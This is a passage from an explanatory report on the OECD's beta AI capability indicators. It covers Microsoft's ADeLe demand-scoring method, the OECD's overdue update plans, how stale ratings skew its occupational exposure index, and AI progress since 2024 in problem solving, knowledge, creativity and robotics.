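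ADeLe first measures what questions demand and then what AI systems can do. Eleven of its 18 scales cover cognitive demands, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it involves, which can also make it harder. Each scale has a rubric, or scoring guide, that runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with three sample questions at every level. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced almost 290,000 scores.

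Five people scored a sample of questions, and their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 generally counts as good. They then used a Delphi process to settle on a common set of scores, and GPT-4o's agreement with those scores averaged 0.86.

To measure ability, Zhou and colleagues ran 15 LLMs on the questions. For each type of demand and each level, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher, and fitted a curve to the model's success rate. In its basic form the curve is

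P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>k(d − a)</sup>)

where d is the level of demand, k is how steeply success falls as demand rises, and a is the model's ability. When demand equals ability, the chance of success is 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge, so it would answer about half the questions at that level correctly. Adding harder questions to the test would lower its average score but should barely change its ability.

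A 50% success rate is a much lower bar than the OECD's requirement of consistent and reliable performance. ADeLe divides metacognition into the same three parts as the OECD's scale, and on one of them, recognising what one does and does not know, LLMs typically had abilities of around 3 to 4. The OECD rated LLMs at 2 for metacognition. The two sets of levels have different descriptions, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the lower bar probably explains part of the gap.

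Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the demand scores could predict which questions an LLM would answer correctly. They trained a simple statistical model on the 18 scores and a measure of how hard each answer was to guess. They evaluated its predictions by AUROC, the probability that a question the LLM gets right receives a higher predicted chance of success than one it gets wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The simple model took four seconds to train and averaged 0.84 on familiar tasks, the same as a fine-tuned language model that took 300 hours. On tasks left out of training, the simple model scored 0.81 and the fine-tuned model 0.79. When the researchers left out entire benchmarks, the simple model's score fell to 0.75.

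*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. This figure may be the preprint's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct. On new tasks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.85.

Many benchmarks turned out to require abilities other than the ones they are supposed to test, or to cover only a narrow range of difficulty. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning, for example, also required considerable competence in most other areas. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on an easy reasoning test and below 15% on a hard one. An expert rating AI for the OECD could therefore rate it too high or too low by relying on a benchmark's name and headline score.

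The results make the OECD's level 1 rating for LLMs in problem solving look harsh. GPT-4o answered 71% of ADeLe's questions correctly and o1 answered 84%. The questions include problems in mathematics, science and medicine. The OECD's level 3 covers problems in these subjects that are described in everyday terms. A high average score does not rule out brittleness, but it is hard to reconcile with a rating of level 1, two levels below level 3.

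However, ADeLe could not replace the OECD's experts. People still have to write the rubrics, and the first version covers only text. It has few questions on spatial reasoning, only about 300 on understanding other minds, and too few hard questions to find the limits of the best models. Microsoft says ADeLe could in future be extended to robots and to AI that handles images.

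## What does the beta label mean, and have the promised updates come?

The beta label applies to the scales as well as the ratings. In its method chapter, the OECD says it still needs to add capabilities that the nine scales miss, improve how the scales fit together, and decide which humans each scale uses as a baseline. It also needs to create a process for regular reviews, since none existed when the indicators came out in June 2025.

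Two of the structural problems could affect the ratings. First, the scales overlap. Hallucination counts against LLMs on several of them, so reducing it could raise several ratings at once. Second, some systems consist of several agents, which are AI programs that pursue a goal with some independence. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers combine specialised agents that work together and check each other's output. The OECD has yet to work out how its level descriptions apply to such a team, whose members may each lack some of the capabilities of a level.

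The OECD made a first full version conditional on stakeholder feedback and a systematic protocol for updates. It has made progress on feedback, since the technical report of November 2025 responds to early criticism. The protocol depends on a timetable that the OECD published with the beta.

### The draft scale for consciousness

The OECD could add the draft consciousness scale from the technical report. It gives no reason in the report's abstract for leaving this scale out of the beta. A likely reason is that the other nine scales rate what AI can do, and researchers have no agreed way to tell from a system's behaviour whether it is conscious.

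Because of the draft, sources differ on the number of indicators. The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, in its note on the OECD technical report, counts ten, including consciousness. The OECD's later work still uses nine. Hobbs and colleagues describe nine in February 2026, and *The OECD AI exposure measure*, published that May, compares AI with occupations in the same nine domains.

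### How an update is meant to work

The OECD planned to regularly track new results on the benchmarks already linked to the scales, search the scientific literature for new benchmarks worth linking, and turn the results into statements about where AI stands on each scale. Its network of AI researchers and psychologists would then vet these statements.

Outside researchers can submit benchmarks or other evaluations for any capability on the scales through an online repository, which the OECD launched with the June 2025 report. The OECD and its expert group then decide whether each submission is suitable for a future update.

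Suppose a laboratory submits a test of unloading a dishwasher, the typical task at level 4 of the manipulation scale. The experts would have to agree that the test represents level 4 fairly, and then that the best robots pass it reliably enough. The OECD's plan includes no pass mark, so experts would have to make a fresh judgement before a new result could change a rating.

Benchmarks would also leave gaps, especially in social interaction and at the upper levels of most scales. To fill them, the OECD planned a monthly survey asking AI experts whether they agree with short statements about what AI can do. It modelled the survey on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, who respond to similar statements about economic questions. The OECD expects the survey to give early notice when researchers start working on capabilities that used to be too difficult. Recruitment may be a problem,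 since most of the computer scientists approached for an earlier one-off survey never completed it, and a monthly panel requires a much longer commitment.

The OECD planned two more activities that look further ahead. In the first, groups of experts would study the main AI research plans and describe which missing capabilities might be close to a breakthrough. The second would be a workshop to identify levels that lack adequate tests, as a first step towards a testing programme run independently of AI developers.

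### What had appeared by December 2026

| Promise | Planned date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | June 2025 | Published in November 2025 |
| Method for updates | End of 2025 | No announcement found |
| First update | Beginning of 2026 | No new ratings found |
| Monthly expert survey | From 2026 | No announcement found |
| First study of likely breakthroughs | 2026 | None found; a related paper on scenarios appeared in February 2026 |
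| Workshop on missing tests | 2026 | No announcement found |
| Development of new tests | From 2027 | Not yet due |
| Comparison with occupations | No date given | Published in May 2026 |

The most recent version of the OECD project page found for this report dates from June 2026. It features the exposure measure and lists the November 2025 publications, but mentions no new ratings, survey or workshop. An update in the second half of the year is possible, but no news of one was found. If none has appeared, the first update is about eleven months late and the ratings are just over two years old.

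The OECD left its timing flexible by saying it would pursue these activities once it had "suitably refined" the beta. But it also gave dates, and it had promised from the start that the indicators would be responsive to progress in AI.

The scenario paper by Hobbs and colleagues comes closest to the promised study of breakthroughs. It draws on expert interviews and describes how far AI might advance by 2030 on each of the nine scales. However, the OECD's foresight unit led the work, and the paper sets out four broad scenarios, from stagnation to rapid acceleration, without probabilities. The planned study, by contrast, was to examine particular lines of research and judge which missing capabilities they might produce.

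The paper considers evidence up to October 2025, including gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scores above those of human experts on a test of doctoral-level science. But because the ratings had not been updated, it starts from those of November 2024, and problem solving is still at 2. In its scenario where progress stalls, AI in 2030 has exactly the same ratings, which the paper describes as roughly no change from 2025.

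In the beta, the OECD did not decide whether OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were still too brittle for a higher problem-solving rating. It deferred that question to the full version of the indicators and left AI agents released in 2025 to the next edition.

### How an old rating changes the exposure measure

The age of the ratings matters for their main published use, the exposure measure. Its AI Capability Gap index compares the level a job requires in each domain with AI's rating in that domain. A low value means AI is close to what the job requires.

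Published summaries don't give the formula, but the simplest version would be

G = Σ max(0, r − a)

where r is the level the job requires in a domain, a is AI's rating in that domain, and the sum runs over all nine domains. The "max" means that a surplus in one domain can't make up for a shortfall in another. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* calls the result a "total gap index", which suggests a sum. The published values also fit a sum better than an average. With AI at level 2 or above everywhere, the average gap per domain could never exceed 3, but some groups of occupations score about 6.

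Teaching is a useful example because the OECD had already estimated what one of its tasks, adapting lessons and materials to students' different needs, requires. A teacher has to explain things clearly to students from different backgrounds and respond to their emotions, which the OECD put at level 5 for language and for social interaction. The teacher also has to work out why a student or group doesn't understand, which it put at level 4 for problem solving. The OECD called these estimates tentative.

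The table below shows the gap based on the November 2024 ratings and on the hypothetical scores that Hobbs and colleagues give for 2030 if progress slows.

| Domain | Required level | AI, November 2024 | Gap | AI, "progress slows" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | | 7 | | 4 |

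A one-level rise in each domain reduces the gap from 7 to 4, although teaching itself has not changed. If the ratings are one level too low, the index makes this task look much safer from AI than it is.

InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but LPL’s chief economist sees potential* (2026) reports an overall gap of 5.8 for educational occupations, less than the 7 that the example's single teaching task produces in only three domains. The final measure presumably assigns teaching lower requirements on average than the tentative example did, or uses a different formula.

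*The OECD AI exposure measure* refers in its abstract to "current AI systems" without dating the ratings it uses. It almost certainly uses the November 2024 ratings, since no others seem to have existed when it came out in May 2026, and Hobbs and colleagues had used the same ratings three months earlier.

An outdated rating matters more for jobs with mid-sized gaps than for those AI can already nearly do. Office and administrative occupations have an overall gap of only 0.8, and billing clerks, file clerks and data entry keyers are at or near zero, so better AI can hardly narrow their gaps further. InvestmentNews reports that if AI's cognitive capabilities rose by one level, exposure would spread to computer and mathematical occupations, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. If AI has already reached that level, these occupations are exposed now, but the index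 doesn't show it.

The OECD presents the index as a measure of potential exposure, and says that job losses also depend on costs, regulation and what societies choose to do. Those caveats concern what happens after AI becomes capable of the work, so they don't correct for a rating that is too low.

### Problem solving since November 2024

Since the ratings, AI has progressed most clearly in problem solving. Besides the Olympiad and science results, Hobbs and colleagues report that in 2025 AI reached gold-medal level at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for top university teams. They also cite a test of precisely specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, including industrial engineers and nurses. Expert graders judged the leading system's work equal to or better than a person's 47.6% of the time.

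It is less obvious what this means for the OECD's scale. An OECD level 2 system solves complex professional problems "framed using conventional domain abstractions", and contest problems are similarly precise. In 2024, LLMs could already take on the everyday-language problems of level 3, but their brittleness and narrow range limited them.

The range has widened since then, but AI was still brittle in October 2025. Hobbs and colleagues describe models that still did poorly on systematic reasoning tasks unlike those in their training data. They also report the length of tasks that AI could complete on its own, measured by the time a human expert would need. For software engineering, this length had been doubling every seven months, and their estimates imply that it had reached about two hours. For navigating real websites, it was only about two minutes. AI succeeds only half the time on tasks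 of these lengths, well short of the consistent performance the OECD asks for.

Progress in mathematics and coding alone may be enough to make the 2 for problem solving out of date, even if mathematics is a special case because computers can check the answers, which they can't do in medicine or law. Hobbs and colleagues considered almost this case in a variant of their stagnation scenario, where AI gets better at mathematics and coding, including theorem proving, but the gains don't carry over to other fields. They still gave that variant a 3 for problem solving. They also gave a 3 to their scenario of slower progress, in which AI reaches researcher-level reasoning in mathematics and science by mid-2030. These scores are hypothetical and come from a working paper, so they can't replace a new official rating.

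The case for level 4 is much weaker. At that level, AI has to identify the problem in a complicated social situation, as in the teaching example. Contest problems are already defined, so solving them provides little evidence of this skill. Hobbs and colleagues list real-world problems and changing social situations among the areas where people still outperformed AI in 2025, but their source is the OECD's own report on the indicators.

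### Knowledge, hallucination and learning

On the knowledge scale, by contrast, LLMs were already at level 3 in November 2024. The OECD says that to go higher, they would need capabilities such as learning from interaction with the world and identifying gaps in their knowledge.

Hallucination, which AI overcomes only at level 5, still made systems substantially less reliable in 2025, according to Hobbs and colleagues. In their scenario of slower progress, AI can answer expert-level questions on any topic by 2030 but still hallucinates occasionally, and its knowledge score stays at 3.

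Learning is the harder obstacle to overcome. Hobbs and colleagues found that as of October 2025, AI memory mostly consisted of keeping notes and fitting more text into a model's context window, the amount of material it can process at once. Neither changes what the model has learned. Developers might approximate continual learning by gradually improving these methods, or they might need a new approach. Better contest results don't show whether a model can learn continually, because it can solve a problem without learning anything lasting. The evidence against a 3 for knowledge is therefore weaker than the evidence against a 2 for problem solving.

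### Originality and the physical world

The OECD's experts also thought that LLMs could not produce anything substantially distinct from existing human knowledge, so they placed LLMs at level 2 for creativity. Hobbs and colleagues agree that AI lags behind people here, but they note that methods such as reinforcement learning (which rewards a system for actions that work) and evolutionary agents have produced novel solutions to certain tasks. Combining LLMs with such methods could make LLMs more creative. The official creativity rating was already 3 because of AlphaZero, so this would change the OECD's account of LLMs more than the rating.

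Progress has been slower in the physical domains. The OECD described level 2 robots as working in "mostly static, semi-structured environments". Hobbs and colleagues report that by October 2025 robots had become much better at interpreting their surroundings, and that specialised machines such as prosthetics and industrial systems had improved significantly. General physical skills remained difficult because good training data were scarce and robots coped badly with new environments and long sequences of actions. In the slower-progress scenario, both manipulation and robotic intelligence are still at level 2 in 2030.
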